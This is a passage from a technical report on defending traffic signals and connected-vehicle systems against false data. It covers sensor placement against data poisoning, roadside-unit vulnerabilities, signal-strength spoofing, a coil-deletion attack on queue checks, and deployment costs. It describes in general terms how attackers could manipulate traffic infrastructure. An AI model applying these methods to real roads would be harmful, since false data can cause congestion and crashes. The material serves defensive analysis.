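On average, the detector warned of the near-crash 1.4 seconds ahead when the camera was slow, but only 0.4 seconds ahead when V2X was disrupted. Because 0.4 seconds is shorter than the reaction times in Newell's model, a human driver could not act on the warning in time. An automated car might have time to brake, but the roadside unit would have to warn it over the V2X channel that the attack had disrupted.

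The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Integrate Reconstruction Networks and Adaptive Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026), a list of lessons from the report, nevertheless recommends using roadside infrastructure as "an independent verification layer". The department's summary of the findings, *A Cybersecurity-Enhanced Connected and Automated Vehicle System Achieved up to 96 Percent* (2026), says that the vehicle paths came from a signalised intersection, but the report describes a roundabout. This matters when choosing a site, because the researchers tested the method only on cars merging into a roundabout, and it would need new training data to monitor an intersection with traffic lights.

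## Choosing which roads to monitor when sensors are scarce

A camera or coil can check only reports about the roads it covers, so an authority with few sensors has to decide where they would help most. *Sensing Resource Allocation Against Data-Poisoning Attacks in Traffic Routing* (Yu, Thorpe and colleagues, 2024) treats this decision as an optimisation problem. In its model, a planner uses reported traffic volumes, which an attacker may have falsified, to choose routes that minimise drivers' total travel time. The planner can verify the volumes in only a few parts of the network, for example with a drone that has limited flight time.

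### What the planner knows

The planner directs y_j vehicles onto road j, which already carries f_j other vehicles. The travel time on that road is

φ_j = b_j + w_j · ((f_j + y_j) / c_j)⁴

where b_j is the travel time when the road is empty, c_j is its capacity and w_j is a weight for congestion. The planner minimises the sum of y_j · φ_j over all roads while getting every driver to their destination. However, it sees only the reported volume:

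f̂_j = f_j + a_j

Here a_j is the number of vehicles the attacker has invented. Yu and colleagues assume that the attack is one of several known types. Under type i, a_j follows a normal distribution with mean μ_j^i and standard deviation σ_j^i, independently on each road. The planner knows these distributions, the road network and how many drivers want to make each trip, but not which type of attack is happening.

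The attack comes first, and the planner then chooses which roads to monitor. The sensors reveal a_j on those roads, and the planner chooses the routes. The attacker has no goal and doesn't respond to the sensors, so the model isn't strictly a game. This order of events suits drones better than coils, because the planner uses the falsified reports to decide which roads to monitor. An authority installing fixed sensors would have to choose their locations using typical traffic volumes.

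### From attack types to sensor positions

For each attack type, the planner computes the best routes assuming that type of attack is happening. It then groups the types that lead to nearly the same routes, because it doesn't need to distinguish between them. For example, if all the drivers are travelling in the south of a city, it makes no difference which northern suburb has false traffic.

Next, the planner calculates how well each part of the network, k, would distinguish two types, i and h, from different groups:

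M_ih,k = Σ (μ_j^i − μ_j^h)² / ((σ_j^i)² + (σ_j^h)²)

The sum covers all roads j in part k. M is large if the two attacks would add very different numbers of vehicles there compared with the random variation. (Yu and colleagues write this with matrices, and one of their definitions has standard deviations where variances belong.)

Finally, the planner sets x_k to 1 for each part it will monitor and to 0 for the others. Monitoring part k costs q_k, and the total cost, Σ q_k x_k, must stay within the budget γ. For each pair of types i and h, the monitored parts give a total difference of u_ih = Σ M_ih,k x_k. The planner makes the smallest u_ih as large as possible so that, if the budget allows, every important pair can be distinguished. If several choices tie, it takes the one with the highest average u_ih.

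Once the sensors reveal the false volumes on the monitored roads, the planner gives each attack type a weight, ω_i, proportional to how probable those volumes are under that type. This detection rule has no alarm threshold. The planner uses the true volumes for monitored roads and, for all other roads, averages the travel times expected under each attack type, weighted by ω_i.

### Three roads and one sensor

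Suppose 100 drivers have to cross a bridge and then take either a river road or a hill road. The reported volumes are 3,000 vehicles on the bridge, 1,200 on the river road and 700 on the hill road. The river road takes 10 minutes when empty and the hill road takes 15. Both roads have a capacity of 1,000 vehicles and a congestion weight of 10 minutes.

An attacker has added about 600 vehicles to the report for one of the three roads. The standard deviation is 100 on every road. The table gives the travel time on each route if the 100 drivers take it, ignoring random variation.

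| Road with the false report | River road (min) | Hill road (min) | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 38.6 | 19.1 | Hill road |
| River road | 12.4 | 19.1 | River road |
| Hill road | 38.6 | 15.0 | Hill road |

The hill road is the better route whether the false report concerns the bridge or the hill road, so the planner only needs to tell each of these attacks apart from an attack on the river road. A sensor on a road that only one of the two attacks being compared affects gives M = 600² / (100² + 100²) = 18.

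| Position of the sensor | Bridge attack or river attack? | Hill attack or river attack? | Smallest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| River road | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Hill road | 0 | 18 | 0 |

The river road is the best place for the sensor, although it carries less than half as much traffic as the bridge. A sensor on the bridge would be useless here because it wouldn't change the planner's choice. If it revealed false traffic, the planner would choose the hill road. If it didn't, the attack could equally well be on the river road or the hill road, and the hill road would still be the safer choice. If the attack were on the river road, each driver would lose 6.7 minutes because of that choice.

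Which roads to monitor depends on the road layout. If there were a second bridge, false reports of traffic on the busy bridge could divert drivers to the other one, so a sensor on the busy bridge might be worthwhile.

The method also assumes that some attack is happening, so it can identify the type of attack but can't rule out an attack altogether. An authority could fix this by adding a type with no false traffic. In this example, that change would leave the sensor on the river road, because accurate reports also favour the hill road.

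### The test on Anaheim's road network

Yu and colleagues tested the method on a standard model of Anaheim, California, with 416 nodes and 914 road links. They divided the network into 27 zip code areas and defined one attack type for each. The planner directed drivers along eight routes between two pairs of origins and destinations, and the other traffic filled half of each road's capacity.

The 27 attack types formed five groups. Attacks in only seven areas changed the best routes, because the eight routes used few of the links. Monitoring five areas was enough to bring the travel cost close to its optimum, while monitoring random areas could leave it much higher, depending on the attack. Yu and colleagues give the costs only in a chart whose axis runs from 140,000 to 220,000, so the worst result can't be much more than 60 per cent above the best.

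Random choice was the only baseline, and it is easy to beat. Five areas picked at random would miss all seven relevant ones 19 per cent of the time. A fairer comparison would have been to monitor the areas where the eight routes carry the most traffic. Five areas are also a lot to monitor, because the planner has to verify every link in them, or about 170 links at an average of 34 per area.

The attacks were also easy to detect. The false volume averaged 30 times the road's capacity, which is impossible, so a simple plausibility check on the reports would find the attacked area without sensors. For a single road, M is 45,000, compared with 18 in the toy network. If the false volume were a tenth of the road's capacity, M would be only 0.5, and random variation could easily hide the attack. The test suggests that the method chooses sensible areas, but not that it works against attacks that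 are hard to detect. Yu and colleagues also say they don't know how the computation scales with network size.

### Unknown demand, faulty sensors and attackers who react

Choosing which areas to monitor requires knowing where drivers want to go. Twenty of Anaheim's areas didn't matter for these two pairs of origins and destinations, but some of them would matter for other trips. A city with thousands of different trips would probably have more relevant areas and need more sensors.

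The model also assumes that sensors make no errors. Ghafouri, Laszka and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Detection of Fault Traffic Sensors Used in Route Planning*, point out that traffic sensors are prone to failure, which can lengthen trips. Suppose the toy network's river road carries 1,200 vehicles, but a faulty coil counts only half of them. The planner would treat the other 600 as false and send drivers into a real traffic jam.

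The most questionable assumption is that the attacker doesn't react. An attacker who knows about the sensor on the river road could attack the hill road instead. Suppose the hill road carries only 100 vehicles and the river road really is congested. If the attacker reports 2,000 vehicles on the hill road, the planner will subtract too few false vehicles, because its attack types allow for only about 600. The planner then sends the drivers along the river road, and each loses more than 23 minutes.

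*Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (Dahan, Sela and Amin, 2017) studies a game between a defender with a limited number of detectors and an attacker who can target a limited number of components. The main example is a gas pipeline network. Both players know the network and each other's resources, but each chooses without seeing the other's choice. The defender wants to detect as many attacks as possible, and the attacker wants as many as possible to go undetected.

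The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. When the attacker can spread attacks across the network, both players choose their targets at random in equilibrium, and the defender monitors every component at least some of the time.

That game counts all undetected attacks equally, but false traffic does more harm on some roads than on others. Suppose an undetected attack delays each driver by 12 minutes on the river road and 6 on the hill road, but causes no delay on the bridge, so the bridge still doesn't need a sensor. If the sensor always stays on the river road, the attacker chooses the hill road and delays drivers by 6 minutes. If the authority places the sensor at random each day, with a two-thirds chance of the river road and a one-third chance of the hill road, an attack on either road delays drivers by an average of 4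 minutes.

*Network Inspection Using Heterogeneous Sensors for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (McCann and Dahan, 2023) extends the game to sensors that differ in how well they detect attacks. If the sensor in this example caught only three out of four attacks, the optimal probability of placing it on the river road would rise to 7/9, and the average loss would be 5 minutes.

An authority can move drones and portable cameras like this, but it can't move coils. According to *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (2018), a defender who moves first can fully deter an attacker only by securing every vulnerable facility. So a few fixed sensors would not stop a well-informed attacker, but they can limit the damage. In the example, a fixed sensor on the river road cuts the worst loss from 12 minutes to 6.

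*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) applies game theory to navigation. An attacker increases the reported travel times on chosen roads to make trips longer overall. A detector uses the recent history of reported times to decide whether to raise an alarm. A correct alarm ends the attack, and a false one incurs a fixed penalty. The researchers trained attackers and detectors in turn, each against the best mix of opponents found so far.

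They tested this on a model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, and on two smaller artificial networks. Against the strongest attacker, their detector kept the increase in total travel time to 38 per cent in Sioux Falls and to 35 and 24 per cent in the other two. The trained attacker was 11 to 22 per cent more effective than the best of the simpler attacks, which included a version of Yu and colleagues' random attack. Planning only for random attacks therefore underestimates the possible damage.

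This detector doesn't use roadside sensors, and substantial delays remain even with it. Eghtesad and colleagues suggest that a navigation service could switch to trusted physical sensors after an alarm. That would help only if the sensors were on the roads that affect drivers' routes.

### Can sensors installed for other purposes verify reports?

Many authorities already have sensors, but they chose the sites for other reasons. Plans that try to keep as many vehicles as possible in contact with roadside units tend to favour busy roads. *Infrastructure Deployment in Vehicular Communication Networks Using a Parallel Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithm* (2025) describes an earlier plan for Málaga, Spain, that concentrated roadside units on busy streets and covered the map poorly. In the toy network, this approach would put the unit on the bridge.

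Predicting traffic across a city requires a different layout. *Sensor Placement for Urban Traffic Interpolation* (Kaiser, 2026) compared ways of choosing sensor sites, measuring how well a model could estimate traffic on streets without sensors. The data were bicycle trips recorded by the Strava app in Berlin and taxi trips in Manhattan. The table gives the average error with as many sensors as each city already had.

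| Choice of sites | Berlin, 34 sensors (bicycles a day) | Manhattan, 8 sensors (taxis an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Streets on the most shortest paths | 30.3 | 125.4 |
| Existing sites | 21.7 | 44.0 |
| Random sites, median result | 13.4 | 48.7 |
| Evenly spread sites | 11.5 | 48.1 |

Central streets were poor places for sensors, perhaps because their traffic is so similar that each extra sensor adds little information. Spreading sensors evenly cut the error of Berlin's existing network by about half, but Manhattan's existing sites were slightly better than evenly spread ones.

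Spreading sensors evenly also helps somewhat with verification, because Wang and colleagues found that the GPS check was weaker when RSUs were far apart. The model's estimate can also serve as a rough benchmark for a street without a sensor. But its average error of 48 taxis an hour is too large to reveal small falsifications. It would also be hard to use the estimate to distinguish a false traffic jam from a real one after an accident, because both differ from the usual pattern. A sensor on the street could show whether the jam was real.

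Detecting false data may require more sensors than predicting traffic does. In *Information-Theoretic Traffic Sensor Placement with Graph-Based Macroscopic Traffic-State Reconstruction*, Zhang and Fakhrmoosavi (2026) reduced a normalised error from 0.178 with sensors on 0.5 per cent of roads to 0.046 with sensors on 10 per cent. Increasing coverage to as much as 30 per cent brought no further improvement, but the extra sensors could still expose false reports on roads whose traffic is normally easy to predict.

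Queue checks need detectors at particular intersections. *Collaborating Unmanned Aerial Vehicle and Ground Sensors* (2025) notes that research on detector placement has mostly focused on network-wide traffic and neglected individual intersections. A layout that works well for predicting a city's traffic may therefore have no detector at the traffic signal an attacker chooses.

The data used to choose sites can also be a weakness. *Selecting New Measurement Locations to Diversify Traffic-Pattern Coverage* (2026) proposes using location histories from phones and connected vehicles to decide where to add traffic counters. The method is cheap and improved volume estimates on real city data. But an attacker who falsified those histories for long enough might steer new counters away from the roads they plan to attack.

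Power grid researchers have faced a similar problem. *Joint Sensor Deployment and Physics-Informed Graph Transformer for Smart Grid Attack Detection* (2026) points out that methods designed to find faults or random anomalies can miss deliberate attacks, so it chooses the sensor sites together with the detection model.

Some studies do place RSUs for security. *Optimizing RSU Placements for Securing Vehicle Platoon Against False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) looks for the smallest number of units along a highway that would protect platoons, which are groups of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate by radio. In *Achieving Multi-Attribute Superiority and Sybil Attack Detection in IoV*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) plan RSU placement for a whole city. Their first algorithm aims for wide coverage and fast accident warnings, with Sybil attack detection as a constraint. A second moves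 units at low cost as traffic changes. In numerical tests, both algorithms detected more Sybil attacks than the methods they were compared with.

Guo and colleagues' approach is attractive because the same units can serve traffic and security. An authority with existing sensors could do something similar by calculating Yu and colleagues' differences for the sites it already has. If an important pair of attacks had a difference near zero, the authority would know where to add a sensor or send a drone. In the toy network, an authority with a sensor on the bridge would find that it can't distinguish an attack on the hill road from one on the river road, and that a second sensor on either road would fix this.

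## What happens when the roadside equipment is attacked

The checks described so far treat roadside data as correct, so the system discards vehicle data that disagrees with it. An attacker who can alter the roadside data can therefore make the system discard accurate vehicle reports.

### Why researchers trust roadside data

In their GPS study, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also target roadside data, either by sending false messages or by flooding a device with network traffic until it stops working. They assume that other security measures have already dealt with these attacks, so that they can concentrate on detection. The assumption has some basis, since loop detectors communicate by wire and roadside units (RSUs) can authenticate their messages.

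An authority owns its roadside units and has far fewer of them to protect than there are vehicles on its roads. But altering one unit can do more harm than falsifying one car's reports, because the unit can mislead every car that passes it.

### The Michigan study of 2014

Ghena, Beyer and colleagues (2014), in *Green Lights Forever*, examined a working network of just under a hundred traffic signals with permission from the Michigan road agency that ran it. The signals were so far apart that the agency used radio links instead of cables. The links were unencrypted, and every device still had its factory username and password. The researchers connected to a radio more than half a mile away, reached the controller at another intersection and changed its lights. All the devices shared one network, so access at any point gave access to every intersection.

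Wired coils in such a network don't guarantee secure infrastructure data, because the wires run only as far as the roadside cabinet. If the queue check runs at the agency's control centre, the coils' readings have to cross the radio link. Running the check in the cabinet avoids that link, but the controller there was open to outsiders.

Some vehicle detectors are wireless. Ghena and colleagues cite work by Cesar Cerrudo of the security company IOActive, who took full control of one installed in the road surface. Some of these detectors are buried in the roadway, where nobody can reach them to install an update that requires physical access.

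The maker of the Michigan controllers replied that it had followed the industry standard, and that "it is that standard which does not include security". In the same month, the US Federal Highway Administration alerted state transport departments to the study in its *Cyber Security Advisory* (2014) and recommended known ways to protect the link between the control centre and the roadside.

### Weaknesses and incidents since 2025

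The equipment has changed since 2014, but it still has serious weaknesses. In August 2025, public databases registered several in two RSU models made by Kapsch TrafficCom. CVELogic's *kapsch ris-9160_firmware CVE Vulnerabilities (6)* lists six for one of the models. *CVE-2025-25732* (2025), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that an attacker can replace the stored password data and gain full control of the unit. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-25734* (2025) describes a start-up console that requires no password and lets an attacker run other software.

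Five of the six vulnerabilities have medium severity scores, between 4.6 and 6.8 out of 10, partly because some of the attacks require physical access to the device. GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, lists this requirement for the vulnerability with the lowest score. Needing physical access is a weaker barrier for a box on a roadside pole than for a server in a locked room.

A hardware security module, a chip that stores the signing key, can stop an attacker who controls a roadside unit from copying the key, but may not stop them from using it on the unit to sign false coordinates. Sources disagree about whether such chips are practical. Roads & Bridges' *Keep your guard up*, by researchers at Clemson University, calls them infeasible because of cost and maintenance. USDOT's *Implementation of Cybersecurity Measures to Intelligent Transportation Systems Reduced Crashes* (2025)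 lists them among the available defences. Despite its title, the USDOT summary is based on a literature survey, so it doesn't settle the question with field data.

Cameras have software weaknesses too. Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *[Control systems] CISA ICS security advisories (AV25–838)* (2025) lists an American advisory on several makes of CCTV camera, though not specifically traffic cameras. Hale (2026), in *Smart Highways Need Stronger Protection*, reports that Georgia Tech researchers began working with Georgia's transport department in December 2025 to secure its highway sensors, cameras and controllers.

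The incidents of 2026 were much cruder than anything in these advisories:

- A British group calling itself the "blade runners" damaged hundreds of traffic lights with radar-like sensors, according to Daily Baltic's *UK group damages hundreds of smart traffic lights* (2026). The sensors don't photograph people or number plates, but official explanations failed to calm fears of surveillance.
- In Pittsburgh, someone cut the fibre-optic lines that control warning signs on a major road (WPXI's *Fiber optic lines controlling messaging boards that keep drivers safe* (2026)).
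- In Lakewood, Washington, a drunk driver hit a control box and knocked out nearby signals (KIRO 7's *DUI driver hits Lakewood traffic control box, knocking out traffic signals nearby* (2026)).

All three incidents destroyed equipment or cut connections, and none involved false data. A missing reading is easier to notice than a false one, but it leaves the vehicle data unchecked. An attacker could therefore disable a coil and then falsify travel times.

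An attacker can cause a similar effect without visiting the site by flooding a radio channel. In the Clemson researchers' simulation, a flood reduced the share of vehicle data that a roadside safety application received from 93 to 10 per cent. Their software defence reduced dangerous conflicts between vehicles by 60 per cent during the attack. The application warned drivers at a stop sign, so the test doesn't show how well a position check would work during such an attack.

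### False signals behind genuine messages

An attacker can also retransmit the RSU's genuine messages at a different strength without tampering with the RSU. The signature stays valid, but the car infers the wrong distance from the signal.

In open space, received power falls with the square of the distance, so a signal that arrives 17 per cent weaker makes the RSU seem 10 per cent farther away. A stronger signal makes it seem nearer. When distance is estimated from signal timing, retransmission can only add delay, so it can make the RSU seem farther away but not nearer.

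A car can detect some of these attacks using its own motion record. Suppose the car from the earlier ranging example passes an RSU 5 metres to one side of its path and measures its distance from the RSU at three points, 12 metres apart along its path.

| | First distance (m) | Second distance (m) | Third distance (m) | Do the distances fit the car's movement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine signal | 13 | 5 | 13 | Yes |
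| Every distance 10% too long | 14.3 | 5.5 | 14.3 | No, the third should be 12.0 |
| Distances adjusted one by one | 15 | 9 | 15 | Yes, for a path 9 m from the RSU |

A constant distortion produces distances that are inconsistent with any straight 24-metre drive. But an attacker who follows the car and adjusts the signal at each point can simulate a path 4 metres to the side, about the width of a lane. The benchmark from the roadside units would then be wrong, and the car would treat its correct GPS position as spoofed. Wang and colleagues' tests vary the random noise in the benchmark but do not include a systematic error like this one.

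Cameras can also be attacked with false physical signals. *Hacking traffic cams, DVRs, and autonomous cars with a flashlight* (Laskov, 2026) summarises research on road cameras that combine several exposures into one image. Rapidly pulsing light made the images too dark, too bright or distorted. Encrypting the video would not help, because the light damages the image before it can be encrypted. In the traffic signal check, a car sending accurate data could then appear to be sending false data, as it could when a truck blocks the camera's view.

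### How one missing car turns the check against correct data

In the earlier example, 15 cars queue at an intersection and the coil lies under the sixth place. Once the queue moves, cars cross the coil every 2 seconds, and the software takes the first gap of about 4 seconds as the end of the queue. This time all the phones report accurate travel times, which give the correct estimate of 15 cars. But the coil's record omits the ninth car, which crossed at 45.5 seconds.

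The record now has a 4-second gap between the eighth car and the tenth. The software treats the eighth car as the end of the queue, so the benchmark estimate is 8 cars and the discrepancy is 8 − 15 = −7. This is larger in magnitude than the −5.1 that falsified travel times caused in the earlier example, so a detector that catches that attack would probably raise an alarm here too. The correction would then replace the correct estimate of 15 cars with the incorrect estimate of 8.

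| | Coil's estimate (cars) | Travel-time estimate (cars) | Result without the check | Result with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false data | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| False travel times | 15 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 15 |
| Coil omits one car | 8 | 15 | 15 | 8 |
| Both false, in agreement | 20 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 20.1 |

An attacker who can delete one car from the coil's record doesn't have to falsify any vehicle data. If the signal allows 2 seconds of green for each queued car, it gives 16 seconds to a queue that needs 30 to clear. With 30 seconds of red, 11 or 12 cars arrive in each cycle but only 8 leave, so the queue grows by three or four cars per cycle if the error recurs.

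The tagging step could add to the harm, because it looks for vehicles whose reports disagree with the coil. In this example all the honest reports lie on one line, so the step would tag no vehicles. With ordinary scatter in the delays, it would choose the group of vehicles whose reports came closest to the false benchmark and might tag honest vehicles outside that group.

A worn coil that misses a car would produce the same record without any attacker. ITS UK's *Stuck on Red*, a campaign by the British transport technology industry, warns that much traffic signal equipment has reached the end of its life or will within a few years.

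Whether the correction is worth having therefore depends on how often coils fail. Suppose every alarm comes from one of the two single-source errors in the table. Trusting the coil produces an error of 7 cars when the coil is wrong, and trusting the travel times produces an error of 5.1 cars when they are wrong. On average, the coil is the better choice only if it causes less than 5.1/(7 + 5.1), or 42 per cent, of the alarms. Where attacks are rare and coils are old, coils could easily cause a larger share.

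### Graded trust and voting

An authority can reduce the risk by not relying entirely on the coil. It could blend the two estimates, or limit how far the coil can move the result. It could also add a third source, such as a camera, and take the median. The table applies these rules to the same two errors, with a true queue of 15 cars and a third source that is two cars too high.

| Rule after an alarm | Result with false travel times | Result when the coil omits a car |
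|---|---|---|
| Use the coil's estimate | 15 | 8 |
| Keep the travel-time estimate | 20.1 | 15 |
| Average the two | 17.6 | 11.5 |
| Move towards the coil by at most 3 cars | 17.1 | 12 |
| Take the median with a third estimate of 17 | 17 | 15 |

With only two sources, any rule that improves accuracy when one is attacked reduces it when the other is. Averaging and capping prevent the worst result and cost almost nothing because they need only software. For vehicle positions, the weights shouldn't come from the car's filter, which a stealthy attack can corrupt. They could instead reflect each device's past reliability, although an attacker could still take over a device with a good record.

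The median of three sources does better because a single false source can't push it outside the range of the other two. With five sources, the median can withstand two false ones. Comparing three or more sources also points to the one that is probably wrong, which isn't possible with only two.

The evidence from transport is indirect. The robust queue estimate for connected cars worked well in simulation, but it combined many reports of the same kind. FusionRipper shows that adding a different kind of sensor may not be enough, because LiDAR didn't protect Apollo once the filter gave the false GPS readings more weight. Giving each source an equal vote would reduce this vulnerability, but a poor sensor would then count as much as a good one.

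The sources must also be independent. A coil and a camera at the same intersection in the Michigan network would have sent their data over the same open connection, so one intruder could have controlled two of the three votes. A third source is therefore most useful if it has its own connection and passwords, which add to the cost of each site on top of the sensor. Wang and colleagues object to redundant sensors in cars partly because there are so many cars to equip. That objection is weaker at the roadside, where one extra sensor serves all passing traffic.

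### Physical consistency rules

The coil's own record contains evidence of the error. After a queue ends, cars cross the coil about 4 seconds apart. In the falsified record, more cars follow the 4-second gap at 2-second intervals, which means the queue was still moving off. A rule that checks the next few gaps before recording the end of the queue would catch this error without new equipment.

A careful attacker could delete every second car from the detector's record, starting with the ninth, so that all the later gaps are at least 4 seconds. This removes four cars, so a second detector farther along the road would count four more than the first. Comparing the counts is easy where a second detector exists, but many roads have only one. If both detectors report through the same controller, an intruder could alter both records to match.

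Traffic signal cabinets already contain a separate hardware safeguard, the malfunction management unit, which prevents conflicting greens. If the controller commands a forbidden combination of lights or too short a yellow, the unit overrides it and puts the lights into a safe flashing state. Ghena and colleagues credit this device with preventing much more dangerous attacks. However, it checks only what the lights show, so it wouldn't detect a permitted signal plan based on false queue data.

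### Secure ranging

Measuring distance with a two-way exchange is a stronger defence for RSU positions than a consistency rule. The car sends a random number, the RSU replies with a value that only it can compute from that number, and the car times the round trip. Attackers can delay the reply but, in principle, can't send it early, because they don't know the number in advance and no signal travels faster than light. The car and the RSU don't need synchronised clocks, but the car must know precisely how long the RSU takes to reply.

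With two RSUs, the car can check its position along the road. Suppose it is on a straight road between units 500 metres apart, 200 metres from one and 300 from the other. To make it seem 4 metres closer to the first, an attacker would need to change the measured distances to 196 and 304 metres. The attacker can lengthen a measured distance but not shorten it, so the car would measure 200 and 304 metres. These add up to more than 500 metres, which reveals the attack.

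The protection is much weaker for the car's sideways position. If the car moves 4 metres sideways, its distance from an RSU 200 metres ahead changes by less than 20 centimetres, so ordinary ranging errors could hide a lane change. Units on both sides of the road would help, but mainly while the car is close to them.

Secure ranging also requires more than listening to a broadcast, because each car needs its own exchange with the RSU and both ends need precise radio hardware. To keep cars within reach of two units everywhere, an authority would have to install units with a 500-metre range every 500 metres, three times as many as in the standard layout of Wang and colleagues' tests. Receivers used an encrypted Galileo ranging signal at Jammertest in September 2026, which is field evidence that the timing of radio signals can be protected, but that signal comes from satellites and uses a different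 technique.

### Falling back to fixed timings

If the sources disagree and nothing shows which is right, the signal can run a fixed timing plan that uses none of them. Authorities already do this when detectors fail. Warwickshire County Council's *Traffic camera vandalism* explains that signals with damaged detectors may have to revert to fixed timings, which can increase delays and make the lights less responsive to pedestrians and cyclists. Repairs then cause further roadworks and take money from planned maintenance.

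As a rough guide, going back from I-SIG to ordinary control would increase delay by 36 per cent, about half the increase caused by the most damaging false arrival times. A fixed plan could do worse than that ordinary control, especially if nobody has updated it for years. Ghena and colleagues cite a Boston study in which new timings at 60 intersections were expected to save $1.2 million a year, or about $55 per intersection per day. A few hours on a fixed plan would therefore usually be acceptable, but leaving a poor plan in place for a year would not.

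The fallback also gives attackers a new target, because anyone who can falsify either source can make the two disagree and keep the signal on its fixed plan. Ghena and colleagues found a more serious version of this problem in the malfunction management unit. An attacker could trigger its flashing state remotely, but a technician had to visit the intersection to reset it, so an attacker could disable signals faster than the agency could restore them. A fallback to fixed timings should therefore end automatically once the sources have agreed for several cycles.

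The fixed plan also needs protection, because an intruder in the Michigan network could change the controller's timings. A backup copy that nobody can alter over the network would prevent this, but the authority would have to visit the site for each update. The malfunction management unit already works this way, with its permitted light combinations wired into a circuit board.

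## What a road authority would need to put such checks into service

Many authorities already own sensors for at least one of these checks. In a 2023 American survey, 98 per cent of state highway districts and 94 per cent of local agencies with traffic signals had vehicle detectors at some or all of those signals, according to USDOT's *ITS Technologies at Signalized Intersections* (2025). Loop detectors and video cameras were both common. These are percentages of agencies, so an agency with loop detectors at a tenth of its intersections counts as much as one with them at every intersection.

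Far fewer agencies have adaptive signals, whose timings false traffic data could distort. A queue check is of no use at a signal with fixed timings. In the same survey, 36 per cent of the state districts and 21 per cent of the local agencies used adaptive signals, and most of those districts had them at less than a quarter of their intersections.

V2X is rarer still. USDOT's *Connected & Automated Vehicle Technologies* (2024) reports that 21 per cent of state districts managing main roads and 15 per cent of freeway agencies were developing, testing or deploying connected-vehicle technology in 2023. Georgia is well ahead of most states; METRO Magazine reports that it has more than 1,200 equipped intersections. 5GAA's *C-V2X Technology Reaches U.S. Milestone with the First “Day One Deployment District”* (2025) cites an estimate of $6.5 billion to equip the whole country.

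Very few American cars send V2X messages, and individual projects have dozens or hundreds of equipped vehicles. A pilot in College Station, Texas, has roadside units at five intersections and radios on 49 university buses (Texas DOT, 2026). In Arizona, Maricopa County planned 750 roadside units, some of them virtual, for about 400 vehicles (RCR Wireless News, *DoT releases national V2X plan*). Factory-fitted equipment is arriving, though, and carmakers' own vehicles took part in demonstrations in Texas and Utah in the summer of 2026 (USDOT, *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone*, 2026).

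The camera-based check assumed that at least a quarter of cars were connected, so at most American intersections it would have almost nothing to check. Checking requests for a green light may be more pressing. In the 2023 survey, the most common V2X applications on state-run main roads were signal preemption for emergency vehicles and priority for buses. A single false request can change a signal, and a camera could confirm that a bus is approaching.

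Official counts for Europe and China are harder to find. Volkswagen made V2X standard on the Golf in 2019, so some ordinary cars in Europe have been sending messages for several years. China has concentrated on pilot cities, and its government named 20 of them in 2024.

### Radio spectrum

Roadside units that use the older DSRC standard must stop transmitting on 14 December 2026. The FCC, the US communications regulator, has issued new licences only for cellular V2X (C-V2X) since February 2025. The lawyers Fitzgerald and Harper note that the FCC also declined to compensate agencies for the change.

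The deadline affects even well-equipped roads. USDOT's *Replacing DSRC Roadside Units With C-V2X Units on a 28-Mile Section* (2025) describes Interstate 24 in Nashville, where 125 of 150 roadside units were the older type. The 45-kilometre section would have one unit every 300 metres on average, compared with one every 1,500 metres in the standard layout of the GPS tests. That is enough for a position check, provided that Tennessee replaces the older units and cars can accurately measure their distance from each unit.

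The spectrum available makes accurate ranging difficult. The United States gives V2X 30 megahertz, from 5.895 to 5.925 gigahertz (FCC). The European Union harmonised 50 megahertz for road traffic in 2020, and China assigned 20 megahertz to cellular V2X in 2018. None of these reaches the 100 megahertz that half-metre accuracy required in the simulations of direct radio links discussed earlier. In those simulations, even 40 megahertz was too little to match the noisiest benchmark in the GPS tests.

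An authority could use a different radio for ranging, such as Wi-Fi, or accept a rougher benchmark. USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* (2024) recommends combining dead reckoning, the car's speed data and signal travel times from roadside units for accuracy better than 1.5 metres. A benchmark with that accuracy might expose an offset of several metres but would often miss a smaller one.

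### What the equipment costs

The radio and controller prices below come from a 2020 study of American projects, so an authority should expect to pay more now. The video prices are bids from Virginia in USDOT's *Sample Unit Cost Database*.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Roadside unit | $900 to $5,250 |
| Its design, configuration and testing | $1,000 to $8,000 |
| Signal controller upgrade | $2,200 to $13,000 |
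| Video detection system | $19,300 to $25,400 |
| Upkeep of the V2X equipment, per intersection | $2,000 to $3,000 a year |

Equipping an intersection that needed everything would cost between $23,000 and $52,000, excluding new cables and the software for the check. Georgia estimated that a certificate system for 1,700 intersections would cost $240,000, or about $140 per intersection.

Upkeep is harder to budget for. The yearly figure in the table is from Washington State, while Tennessee's plan allows only $250 a year for each upgraded unit, probably because that amount covers less work. At Washington's rate, ten years of upkeep would cost more than buying and installing the unit. Tennessee's capital costs are also unclear, since the summary's headline gives $1.8 million for the upgrade but the table in the same summary gives $950,000.

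The queue check is the cheapest to start with. If a coil is already installed far enough back from the stop line, the authority needs only travel times and software.

### How many alarms would be genuine

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 7 per cent of clean checks, about as well as the camera-based detector did in simulation. Suppose also that one check in 10,000 takes place during an attack. In a million checks, the detector would catch 95 of 100 attacks and raise 69,993 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 738 would be genuine.

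I-SIG takes a snapshot every 30 to 60 seconds, or roughly 2,000 a day. At these rates, a single intersection would produce a genuine alarm about every five days and 140 false alarms a day, more than any control room could investigate.

The attack rate in this example is a guess. Wang and colleagues describe research on the risk of data poisoning in transport as "sparse" and knew of only one study that had assessed it. If attacks were ten times as common, one alarm in 75 would be genuine, which is still too few to justify acting on every alarm.

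A stricter threshold helps a little. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the camera-based detector still caught about 70 per cent of attacks in mixed traffic, but only one alarm in 144 would be genuine.

### When repeating the check helps

Requiring several alarms in a row is much more effective, provided the attack lasts long enough and the errors are independent. The table shows the independent case and one in which a false alarm has a 50 per cent chance of recurring at the next check. For simplicity, both cases treat missed attacks as independent.

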